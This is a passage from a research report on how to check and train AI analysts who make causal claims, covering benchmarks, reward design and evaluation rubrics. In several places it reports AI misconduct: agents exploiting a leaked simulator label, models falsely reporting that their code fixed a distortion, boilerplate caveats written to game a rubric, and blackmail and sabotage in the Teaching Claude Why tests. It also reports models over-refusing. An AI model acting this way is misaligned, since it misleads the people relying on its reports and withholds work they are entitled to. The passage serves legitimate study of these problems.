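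| Every kind of patient could receive either option | Treated and untreated patients of every kind | Counts for each group, and the prescribing guideline |

For each part, ARGUS searches the paper for sections that contain certain terms and keeps the four best matches. A language model then judges whether each one is relevant. If none is, ARGUS returns "unknown". Otherwise the model judges whether the evidence is adequate and rates the risk as low, medium or high. A high rating means the reported evidence is missing or flawed, but the paper's conclusion could still be true.

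The researchers tested ARGUS without needing to know any true effect. They wrote a short artificial study with good evidence on all eleven parts, then planted one flaw at a time. Some flaws were omissions, such as a deleted section on placebo tests, and others were sections rewritten to describe a faulty design. Because the researchers knew which part each flaw affected, they could check whether that part's risk rating rose to at least medium. In the blood-pressure report, one could plant an omission by deleting the doctor's remark about frail patients, or a faulty design by counting anyone who collected the drug within the year as treated.

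An early version of this test gave a perfect score because the program that planted flaws described them in the same phrases the detector searched for, such as "treated and control have non-zero pre-period coefficients with significant leads". The researchers then rewrote the flaws in ordinary prose and added an automatic check that rejects any test paper containing the detector's phrases. The detector could no longer rely on matching those phrases, but the same team still wrote the rubric, the flaws and the sound study. Flaws from independent experts would make a harder test.

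With the leak closed, the results were as follows. The larger set has three flaws for each part of the rubric.

| Method | Flaws found, of 11 | Flaws found, of 33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 2 (18%) | 8 (24%) |
| One prompt about all eleven parts, with the whole paper | 9 (82%) | 24 (73%) |
| A separate prompt for each part, with the whole paper | 11 (100%) | 29 (88%) |
| ARGUS, with search and abstention | 8 (73%) | 25 (76%) |

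Keyword search missed every faulty design in the smaller set because bad discussions of parallel trends use the same vocabulary as good ones. ARGUS missed three flaws in that set, all of them omissions. It abstained because its search found nothing relevant, whereas a model given the whole paper could detect that something was missing.

All the language-model rows used GPT-4o, an old model, so the results are weak evidence of what a current checker could do. The differences between those three rows could also be due to chance. In an earlier run of the same code, in June 2026, ARGUS scored 11 of 11 and the single prompt scored 5 of 11. The researchers could not determine why the July results differed.

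A useful checker must also avoid flagging sound work. With Claude Opus 4.8, ARGUS found 30 of the 33 flaws, but it also rated nine of the eleven parts of the sound study as medium or high risk, so an alarm from that version is weak evidence of a flaw. With GPT-4o, it flagged only one part of the sound study. Anyone who changes a checker's model therefore has to measure its false alarms again.

### What happened on real papers

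Zhang and colleagues then ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers from the collection behind CAUSALVERIFY, none of which evaluated a carbon price or a similar climate policy. ARGUS abstained on about 40% of the 286 assessments and rated about 44% high risk.

For five of the papers, two outside annotators labelled all eleven parts without AI help and settled their disagreements between themselves. ARGUS abstained on 22 of these 55 assessments, although both annotators had found relevant evidence for 19 of them. Of the 33 it completed, it was more severe than the annotators on 25 and agreed with them on the other 8.

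Most of the model's high risk ratings came from poor search results. Nearly every full paper uses the right vocabulary somewhere, so the search often returned a passage that touched on the topic without describing the relevant check. The model then treated the check as missing and, as instructed, rated the risk high. When the researchers lowered these ratings to medium, agreement with the annotators rose from 8 to 25 of 33. But the annotators had labelled 46 of the 55 assessments as medium, so always answering "medium" would have matched them on 26.

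The annotators may also have been too lenient. One was a student and the other worked at a vocational college, and neither served as a specialist in these methods. They also had to adapt the rubric for 23 assessments because the paper being assessed did not use a standard difference-in-differences design. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how ARGUS fails than of how often it is right.

A checker should distinguish between failing to find a test of parallel trends and establishing that the authors never ran one. That should be easier with an AI analyst's work, because the checker can open the code and data, whereas ARGUS had only the captions of tables and figures. Giving the model the whole paper avoids the search problem but may lead it to guess. When one prompt gave GPT-4o whole papers and told it to answer "unknown" sparingly, it gave that answer once in 275 assessments. Most of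 those papers have no labels, so we don't know how many of the other 274 answers were guesses.

### Evidence about a different assumption

An analyst can also cite sound evidence for the wrong assumption. In the blood-pressure report, the counts of patients on each option support positivity but not the claim that the two groups were at equal risk. A checker that looks only for a reassuring result would accept the counts as support for both.

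*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) presents 49 pairs of questions written to detect this mistake. Both questions in a pair contain identically worded evidence but concern different causal claims. In one pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports parallel trends for sixth-grade results but is the wrong evidence for ninth-grade results.

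Another pair uses reminder letters as an instrument for installing a smart electricity meter. Households that could not install a meter still cut their electricity use, because the letters contained energy-saving tips. This counts against the exclusion restriction, since the letters affected electricity use without a meter. But it is not evidence for or against a different violation, such as pressure from landlords who are renovating.

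The model has to classify the evidence as favouring the claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or concerning a different target. It gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so giving the same answer twice always fails. The task seems clear enough to people, since two reviewers working independently gave the same label to 95 of the 98 questions.

Qwen2.5, a small seven-billion-parameter model, answered only 4 of the 49 pairs correctly. Kong and Li also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state after it had processed each question, and this classifier got 21 pairs right. One interpretation is that the model represents the distinction but doesn't use it well when it answers. However, the classifier was trained on 144 labelled examples, and the model answered without them. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only the model's scores for the four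 options got 8 pairs right, so the extra examples explain part of the gap.

The main experiments used three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and current frontier models could do much better, so the format is more useful than the scores. A developer can take a real diagnostic from an AI-written report, ask a checker about the assumption the diagnostic supports and then about one it doesn't, and see whether the answer changes.

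### Comparing the report with what ran

A checker can find some mismatches between a report and its analysis without judging the assumptions. In the tests by Zhang and Coston, older models sometimes wrote that they had avoided a distortion when their code had left it in. A checker can catch this error by reading the code, and can catch wrong numbers by running the code.

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach on 20 published papers that used a large American cancer registry. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 small claims, such as a single average age. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to reproduce each one, and a number counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published value. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims.

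Of the 420 claims that failed, 251 failed because data were missing or had been revised and 48 because the agent made errors, so most failures were not mistakes in the paper. An AI analyst's report should be easier to check because its data and code are still available, and a mismatch would more often be a real error. The checker should also take the number of analyses from the software's log instead of asking the analyst. A report that passes all these tests could still depend on a false assumption, just as replaying an agent to correct its p-value does not remove confounding.

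A correct result does not show that its explanation is correct either. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated systems, such as a failing greenhouse, in which hidden equations determine what every intervention does. Agents had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. Because the researchers knew the equations, they could grade the repair and the explanation separately. Across 12 models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal explanation. In its first run, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended a working repair in 39% of the systems, but it both did so and explained the mechanism correctly in only 17%.

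### Rerunning the analysis with different choices

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the papers' conclusions depended on debatable choices, using the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced. Several AI systems listed choices behind these findings, such as which tumours to include. They then proposed defensible alternatives and reran the analysis, changing one choice at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each change mattered, from 1 to 9. For 55 of these findings (9.5%), a change made by at least one system received a high score (7 to 9).

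An author with medical expertise examined ten of the high-scoring cases. Nine did not hold up, and one needed further review. In two of the nine, the alternative was probably worse than the original choice. For example, in a paper on bone cancer survival, an agent replaced the registry's category for bone tumours with a list of codes. This added 3,974 records and changed the result from no improvement to a significant improvement, but it also changed which diseases the study covered. The other seven only slightly qualified the conclusions. The tenth case raised the possibility that a paper had wrongly attributed the rise in a rare melanoma to the nasal cavity, but the data were too noisy to settle it.

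The expert review covered only ten cases and the reviewer was a coauthor, so the 90% false-alarm rate may not hold for all the flagged findings. The study also gives no miss rate, because the expert reviewed only high-scoring cases and none of the findings that the systems had passed. Liu and colleagues interpret the results as encouraging evidence that these papers are robust. That is fair for the choices the systems tried, but most of the papers describe trends in cancer rates and survival, and few of their findings depend on unconfoundedness.

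Rerunning a causal analysis in different versions can give false reassurance, because every version may leave out the same hidden cause, such as frailty. A checker should therefore list the shared assumptions next to the range of results.

### Recognising that the data cannot answer

Sometimes an agent should give no estimate. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this. It generates artificial datasets from hidden causal models, with a story that describes the causes. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but how well the soil absorbs water affects both irrigation and erosion, and nobody has measured it. The average effect of irrigation on erosion is not identified in this case, so an agent asked for it should abstain, which the answer format allows.

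Twelve agents each took two exams three times. One exam had 100 tasks modelled on real studies, and the other was harder and had 200 tasks. This table shows how often the agent decided correctly on tasks where it abstained or should have. The last column shows how often it declined an answerable question.

| Agent | Right call, realistic exam | Right call, hard exam | Wrongly abstained, hard exam |
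| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 99% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 84% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 83% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 73% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 57% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29% | 35% | 20% |

At least one current model, GPT-6 Astra, can do this very well. Several others answered nearly every answerable question correctly on the realistic exam but also answered about half of the questions on which they should have abstained. Safety refusals may have lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on that exam; the hard exam left out the stories that had triggered them. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identified when it was not, usually because the agent had found an instrument, which is not enough by itself.

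On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 made the right decision about abstaining 87% of the time when asked about identification, but only 11% of the time when asked for the effect. These percentages are based on few tasks, since the whole exam had only 16 on which the model should have abstained. The gap between the two wordings still fits the earlier evidence that models can recognize assumptions they do not mention. A checker should therefore ask "can these data identify this effect?" as a separate question, preferably before any estimate exists.

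Even a perfect score on CausalDS would not show that a model can suspect an unmeasured cause without being told about it, because the stories describe that cause. A request to analyse hospital records won't usually mention that doctors judged frailty by eye and did not write it down. GPT-6 Astra has shown that it can work out the consequences of an unmeasured cause it has read about, which is easier than suspecting one that nobody has mentioned.

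A benchmark's scoring rules can also discourage caution. ACED includes a set of causal questions and decisions on which giving up earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. An agent therefore does best by always guessing, and a high score is no evidence that it stops when it should. Developers who use such scores as training rewards would teach agents to guess.

### Formal checks

Given a causal diagram, a program can check whether an effect is identified, without relying on a language model's judgment. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) applies this to actions an agent is about to take, such as adding an index to a database. The system requires a diagram and checks whether the action's effect can be computed from past data. If it can, the system computes a lower confidence bound on the benefit and allows the action only if that bound and the cost are acceptable. If it cannot, the system requests an experiment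 when one is inexpensive and reversible, and otherwise abstains.

Rovai tested CIVeX on simulated tasks, including 840 in which a hidden cause could make harmful actions look helpful in past data, or helpful ones look harmful. CIVeX carried out no harmful actions and made the right decision in 84.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same diagram and prompted to reason step by step, also avoided harmful actions but was right in only 65.2%, because it held back too often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 72.2% but carried out a harmful action in 1.0%. Both Claude models are older and were tested with only one style of prompt, and their results cover only five of the seven sets of tasks.

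The advantage on these tasks came from the experiments, because the simulation supplied randomised data whenever CIVeX requested it. When Rovai removed that option, CIVeX was right 45.5% of the time, the same as a rule that refuses every action. The formal check had correctly found that the question could not be answered from the old data, but answering it required new data. In practice, few AI analysts could get a randomised trial of a blood-pressure drug on request.

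CIVeX also guarantees that the probability of carrying out a harmful action stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, but only if the diagram is correct and the data meet several other conditions. For the blood-pressure drug, suppose the diagram shows no cause that affects both treatment and death. The check would then treat the effect as identified and approve the drug, because the lower bound is about 2.8 lives saved per hundred patients, well above the one life needed to justify the side effects. If the diagram instead includes unmeasured frailty with arrows to both treatment and death, the check finds that the same records cannot identify the effect.

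Rovai tested CIVeX on faulty diagrams that left out measured causes but included a mark showing that a hidden path connected the action to the outcome. CIVeX used the mark, did not act on the affected tasks and made no harmful mistakes. The test does not cover the case where an analyst never thinks of frailty, because the diagram would then lack both the cause and the mark. A harder test would remove both.

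### Who should judge the assumptions

One response is to not let language models make causal claims. Models could find data, write code and suggest possible causes, while formal methods determine what follows from a diagram and experts decide whether the diagram is right. A formal method applies the same rule every time, and its user can inspect that rule. In ACED, a simple script that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, close to the best agent's 53%. Experts can add facts missing from both the records and the model's training data, such as how doctors at a particular clinic choose patients.

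This is a good reason to give formal methods and experts the final say, but a weaker reason to exclude models from the checking. Somebody still has to draw the diagram, and a model may suggest a cause that a busy doctor would overlook. The simple script in ACED could not explain the mechanism well. Experts also make mistakes, and the analysts mostly followed their agent's preferences, which had been assigned at random. Experts have little time too, and a checker that narrows 579 findings to 55 saves much of it, even if many of the 55 turn out to be harmless.

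Using a second model as the judge adds less protection than it seems to. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 analyse the papers' research questions independently. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the reports, including its own, and found that none of the 39 comparable reports contradicted the paper's central conclusion. If its own analysis had misinterpreted a method, it could easily have accepted the same error when judging. Different models do catch different things, since 41 of the 55 findings were flagged by only one system. But all of them work from the same records and much the same published literature, so none of them has the information that doctors left out of the records.

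A checker that sees only the report and the records cannot tell whether the listed assumptions are true, even if the list is complete. The records could be the same whether a drug is useful or useless, so an AI analyst could write the same report in either case, and the checker would have to give it the same grade.

The grade should therefore describe the report ("all five assumptions stated, one unsupported") without scoring how likely the effect is to be real. A checker can ask someone who knows the clinics a specific question about the unsupported assumption, such as "Did doctors prescribe this drug less often to frail patients than to other patients of the same age and blood pressure?" The report should then record who answered and what they said.

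## Training models to state assumptions

A developer could use a checker's grades to train the AI analyst, rewarding reports that state their assumptions well. No published study appears to have done this for identification assumptions in observational data. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, such as quiz questions with missing information, and applying it to causal reports is an inference.

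### Why common rewards miss this behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose an analysis of the blood-pressure study scores 1 if its estimate matches a published figure of −5 points, and 0 otherwise. A report that gives −5 scores 1 whether or not it explains that doctors withheld the drug from frail patients, so training does not favour the explanation. If the published study ignored frailty, a model that corrected for it would score 0.

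User ratings are another common reward. A manager who rates a report just after reading it doesn't know whether the drug works, so the rating depends on how useful and convincing the report seems. Confident advice probably gets good ratings, though nobody seems to have measured this for causal reports. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how to train models to behave well in ethical dilemmas, provides a hint from a different problem. When the researchers selected training examples with a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, they got worse results than with a language model prompted to look for the specific misconduct.

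Rewarding good outcomes can also fail to improve a model's explanations. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models design drones for dangerous missions. The models saw damage reports only for drones that survived, and in one scenario many of those had damaged antennas. A working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so the damage had helped those drones survive, and strengthening the antenna would be a mistake even though it looks sensible. The best model's designs survived 68% of the time, compared with a best possible rate of 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, and scores for it stayed near zero even when the design succeeded. A reward for survival would have reinforced those successes without improving the explanations. It would also have reinforced cheating, because some agents identified the hidden scenario from a leaked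 label in the simulator, which raised survival by 18.5 points on average.

Training that rewards correct answers can also make models less likely to say that a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested this with questions such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often invented the missing fact, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Those models are old, and GPT-6 Astra decides almost perfectly when to abstain on CausalDS, which shows that the problem is not inherent in reasoning models.

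### Simulated studies with known hidden causes

Trainers can't learn a drug's true effect from real records with certainty, but they can simulate records using equations they write themselves, including any hidden cause. They then know both the true effect and whether the data can identify it. The CausalDS generator built by Leban and colleagues could supply training exercises, because it can produce new datasets on demand and its scoring penalises both unjustified answers and unnecessary abstentions. So far it has been used only to test models. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) trains models on simulators that gradually become more complex and reports gains in subjects outside the training data, but it leaves reasoning under uncertainty to future work.

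In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) show how much such training can improve the calculations. They generated random causal diagrams with ten variables and turned them into word problems about average effects and other causal quantities. They then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 3,500 of these problems, rewarding it only for the correct final answer and format. The trained model got 93.5% right on a benchmark of similar problems, while OpenAI's much larger o3, an older model, got 55.4%.

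The researchers wanted a model that could explain its assumptions in plain language, but they didn't reward it for explanations. In their sample problem, they also ask the model to imagine a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". This lets the model assume unconfoundedness given the variables in the problem, which an analyst of hospital records cannot take for granted. A model trained only on such problems could learn to treat every description as complete.

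In a test closer to the behaviour needed here, Chen and colleagues removed two necessary conditions from each problem. The trained model gave the right response 86.5% of the time, up from 51.9% before reinforcement learning. But the prompt specified what to output if a condition was missing, so the model didn't have to raise that possibility itself.

A trainer could adapt these problems by deleting the sentence about unmentioned factors and adding a hidden cause, such as frailty. If the trainer describes the hidden cause in the problem, the model practises working out its consequences. If the trainer writes only that doctors chose the patients, the model has to think of frailty without being told, and the trainer can check whether the model's report mentions it because frailty is in the simulator's equations. This second exercise is a proposal, and it would need a limit on how many causes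 the model may name, since a list of 40 would usually include the right one.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, as ACED's scoring does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by asking the model to state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the minus sign is the *Brier score*, a squared error.

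Suppose 60% of an AI analyst's intervals contain the true effect, and the penalty for each interval is the squared difference between the analyst's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the interval contains the effect, 0 if it doesn't). If the analyst always states 90% confidence, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it always states 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. No other stated confidence gives a lower average penalty, because for a true rate p and stated confidence q the average is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

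This reward still favors accurate answers, because a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. Damani and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score, another common penalty, lacks this property. Under that score, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, but it could earn exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and claiming zero confidence.

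Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that came with both, one or neither of the paragraphs needed to answer them. With an ordinary reward for correctness, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1%, compared with 63.0%).

Current AI analysts could benefit from such training. On both CausalDS exams, the models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Leban and colleagues found that three quarters of the intervals that missed it were centred in the right place but too narrow.

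Confidence about identification is harder to train, because it depends on which studies the developer simulates. The interval for the blood-pressure drug, −7.6 to −2.4, contains the true effect if the drug works as estimated and misses it if the drug does nothing. A simulator could generate the same records in either case. The best confidence to state is 50% if the two cases are simulated equally often, and 90% if the drug works in nine simulations out of ten. The model would therefore learn the developer's guess about how common hidden confounding is, and the developer could not use real records to correct it.

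Nobody appears to have tried it, but a developer could at least separate the two kinds of uncertainty by asking the model for two figures. The first would be its confidence that the interval contains the number this analysis would give with unlimited data. The second would be its confidence that this number is the drug's effect. A simulator can score both, and readers could see that only the second depends on an assumption about frailty.

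### Rewarding models for saying what is missing

A confidence of 50% doesn't tell a manager what to ask the doctors. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to identify the missing information as well as to abstain. One of their examples asks for x² + y without defining y. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
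| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The model had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions before training and 68.1% after. The share on which it also identified what was missing rose from 0.6% to 55.1%.

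Liang and colleagues tested what each part of the training does by leaving it out. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model wrongly abstained on 36.2% of them instead of 20.4%. Without unanswerable questions in the training, it abstained on only 4.4% of such questions in the test. Without an initial stage of worked examples, it still abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but identified the missing information on only 8.5%. A model can therefore learn when to abstain without learning to identify what information is missing. In a causal report, the equivalent would be a model that reliably writes "confounding is possible" but never names a specific confounder such as frailty.

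Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, used a similar idea in an assistant that answers online merchants' questions about their shops. They trained its specialised agents on worked examples, without reinforcement learning. The agents learned to return one of four categories, such as "insufficient input", and a short reason when they could not handle a request. The share of requests they handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Most of the test requests were answerable, so the increase doesn't separately measure the quality of the reasons, but it suggests that this kind of training can work in a commercial product.

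Models that analyse observational studies should usually be trained to state their assumptions rather than refuse to answer. A model that abstained whenever the data alone could not establish an effect would refuse almost every such study, including those that could support a decision. A reward could give 1 for reporting an estimate of −5 on the condition that the two groups were at equal risk and naming frailty as the reason to doubt that condition, 0.3 for mentioning confounding only in general terms, and 0 for reporting −5 alone. To discourage needless warnings, it could give −1 for warning of hidden confounding in a sound randomised trial. These values are adapted from Liang and colleagues, and no one has tested them on causal reports.

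### Rubrics, and how a model could game them

Someone has to decide whether a statement is specific enough to earn the full reward. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers a five-point scale for how a model expresses uncertainty about a patient. The last column of this table applies three of the scale's levels to the blood-pressure report.

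| Score | What the response does | Possible wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Hedges generically | "Residual confounding is possible." |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | "The records do not show how frail patients were." |
| 5 | Also separates what is established from what is not, and suggests a useful next step | "Death rates differed by five points. Some of that gap is probably frailty, because doctors withheld the drug from frail patients. Notes from 400 patients would show how much frailer the untreated were." |

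On a separate scale, causal claims score lower if they rest on important unsupported assumptions. Jiang and colleagues designed the rubric for evaluation and have not yet tested whether two raters would give the same scores, so a developer should test this before using the rubric as a reward.

A model could easily game such a rubric by attaching the same list to every analysis. For example, it could end every drug study with "unmeasured frailty, income and health habits may bias the result". That sentence would often be true, and it would probably earn a 3 most of the time because it names specific causes. But a reader who sees it on every report learns nothing from it about the particular study, and may start to skip it.

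A longer list of assumptions makes the problem worse, because it is more likely to contain the one that matters but makes it harder to find. A developer could borrow a rule that Jiang and colleagues use for a related problem. On their scale for seeking information, a model that fails to ask an essential question can normally score no more than 2, however many other relevant questions it asks. The scorer could set the same limit on any causal report that omits the most doubtful assumption or buries it among trivial ones. The scorer would need to know which assumption that is, so a person would have to write an answer key for each real study, whereas in a simulation the equations provide one.

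If a language model does the scoring, training can favor phrases that raise the score without improving the report. Liang and colleagues used a deliberately strict model to judge explanations during training, and a different, stronger one to evaluate the results. This is a sensible precaution, but both models could still accept the same plausible boilerplate.

### A test with matched cases

A scorer can catch boilerplate more easily by comparing two reports. A developer could give the model the same 2,400 records twice, each time with a different description of how patients came to take the drug. The estimate would be −5 both times, but the correct statement about confounding would change.

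| Description | What the report should say |
| --- | --- |
| A computer assigned the drug at random, and everyone followed the assignment | The groups differed at the start only by chance, which the interval covers |
| Doctors chose who got the drug | The estimate is the drug's effect only if the groups were at equal risk, and the records do not show frailty |
| Doctors chose, and the hospital has a different name | The same as in the previous case |
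| A computer assigned the drug at random, but the file omits treated patients who missed a follow-up visit | Random assignment no longer protects the comparison, because the missing patients may have been frailer |
| No information about how patients got the drug | The answer depends on how patients got it, so the analyst should ask |

The model would earn credit for a pair only if both reports were right, the rule Kong and Li used for their paired questions. A model that always warned about frailty would get 50% if the test scored the first two reports separately, but zero if it scored them as a pair. A model that added the warning at random half the time would get 25% under paired scoring.

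The other rows test for shortcuts. A model could learn to drop its warnings whenever it sees the word "random", and the version with missing patients would reveal that. The Infant Health and Development Program file is a real example of such missing data, because a researcher removed some of the treated children from it. The version with a renamed hospital would reveal whether a model changes its statement whenever the prompt changes.

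No published study appears to have run this proposed test on full reports, but parts of it exist. Kirichenko and colleagues made pairs of mathematics and science questions by deleting the context from one copy of each question, and Liang and colleagues trained on data that included such pairs. These pairs test whether a model detects missing information, but not whether it understands why random assignment matters. Planting flaws like those used to test ARGUS could produce more versions.

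Passing would still be limited evidence, because the model could have learned to mention frailty whenever "doctors chose" appears, even in a study where doctors followed a rule based entirely on recorded blood pressure. A developer should therefore use some descriptions only for testing.

### Whether the training carries over

A model trained on drug studies will also have to analyse school programmes and tax policies, and it may not state its assumptions there. Zhang and Coston found that models that named an assumption in one subject often left it out in another.

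*Teaching Claude Why* provides the most detailed evidence on how to make training carry over, although it concerns misconduct, not statistics. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

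The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader audit of misconduct.

The advice data differed from the test-like examples in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why its effect carried over. The quality of the explanations mattered. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%.

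An AI analyst could be trained on conversations in which a junior researcher asks what to disclose about a study. The model would explain why missing data on frailty matters when doctors choose which patients get a treatment, and why it matters much less when a computer assigns the treatment at random. What the model learns from these conversations might carry over to new subjects better than what it learns from thousands of finished reports with the right caveats, but this has yet to be tested.

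The effects of training don't always extend to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like examples lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits. The confidence training by Damani and colleagues carried over only partly to new kinds of questions, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21. That was much better than the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning but seven times the gap on familiar questions.

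The training method also seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues reworded their causal problems and removed the line that named the type of effect, accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points for a model trained to imitate worked solutions, but by about 3 points for models trained with reinforcement learning. That favours reinforcement learning for calculations with a checkable answer. For explanations, *Abstain-R1* suggests that worked examples are needed too.

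### Prompts and fixed templates

Developers can change a model's reports by prompting it, without retraining. Describing the decision in the prompt greatly improved the analyses that Zhang and Coston tested, and asking models to reconsider led them to add many of the caveats that Okumura had found missing from business advice. Two of the training studies also measured the effect of prompting alone.

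| Measure | Without either | Prompt only | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions on which a small model identified what was missing (Liang and colleagues) | 0.6% | 44.4% | 55.1% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (Damani and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The prompt in the first row contained five worked examples, only one of which had an unanswerable question. With the same prompt, an untrained model about ten times larger identified the missing information 60.1% of the time, more often than the small model did after training. It also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. A developer with access to a strong model may therefore gain more from giving it a few good examples than from training a weak one. The prompt in the second row asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which hardly helped. Prompts may work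 better for showing a model what to mention than for making its confidence accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that standing instructions made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem.

A fixed template gets assumptions onto the page more dependably, because software can block a report that has an empty field. For the blood-pressure study, the template could require the condition next to the estimate, the most doubtful assumption, the source for that doubt, and the name of anyone who confirmed the assumption. But the published protocol table with "Randomized" in the wrong cell shows that a template cannot ensure the entries make sense. It also doesn't help a user who asks a question in an ordinary chat.

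A template and a few worked examples are a better starting point than training, because a developer can add both in a day and revise them when they fail. Training is worth its cost mainly for requests that bypass the template, such as a manager's request for a single slide. A developer could use the matched cases to measure all three approaches on the same scale, and should test the template first, because training that doesn't beat it adds expense without improving the reports.
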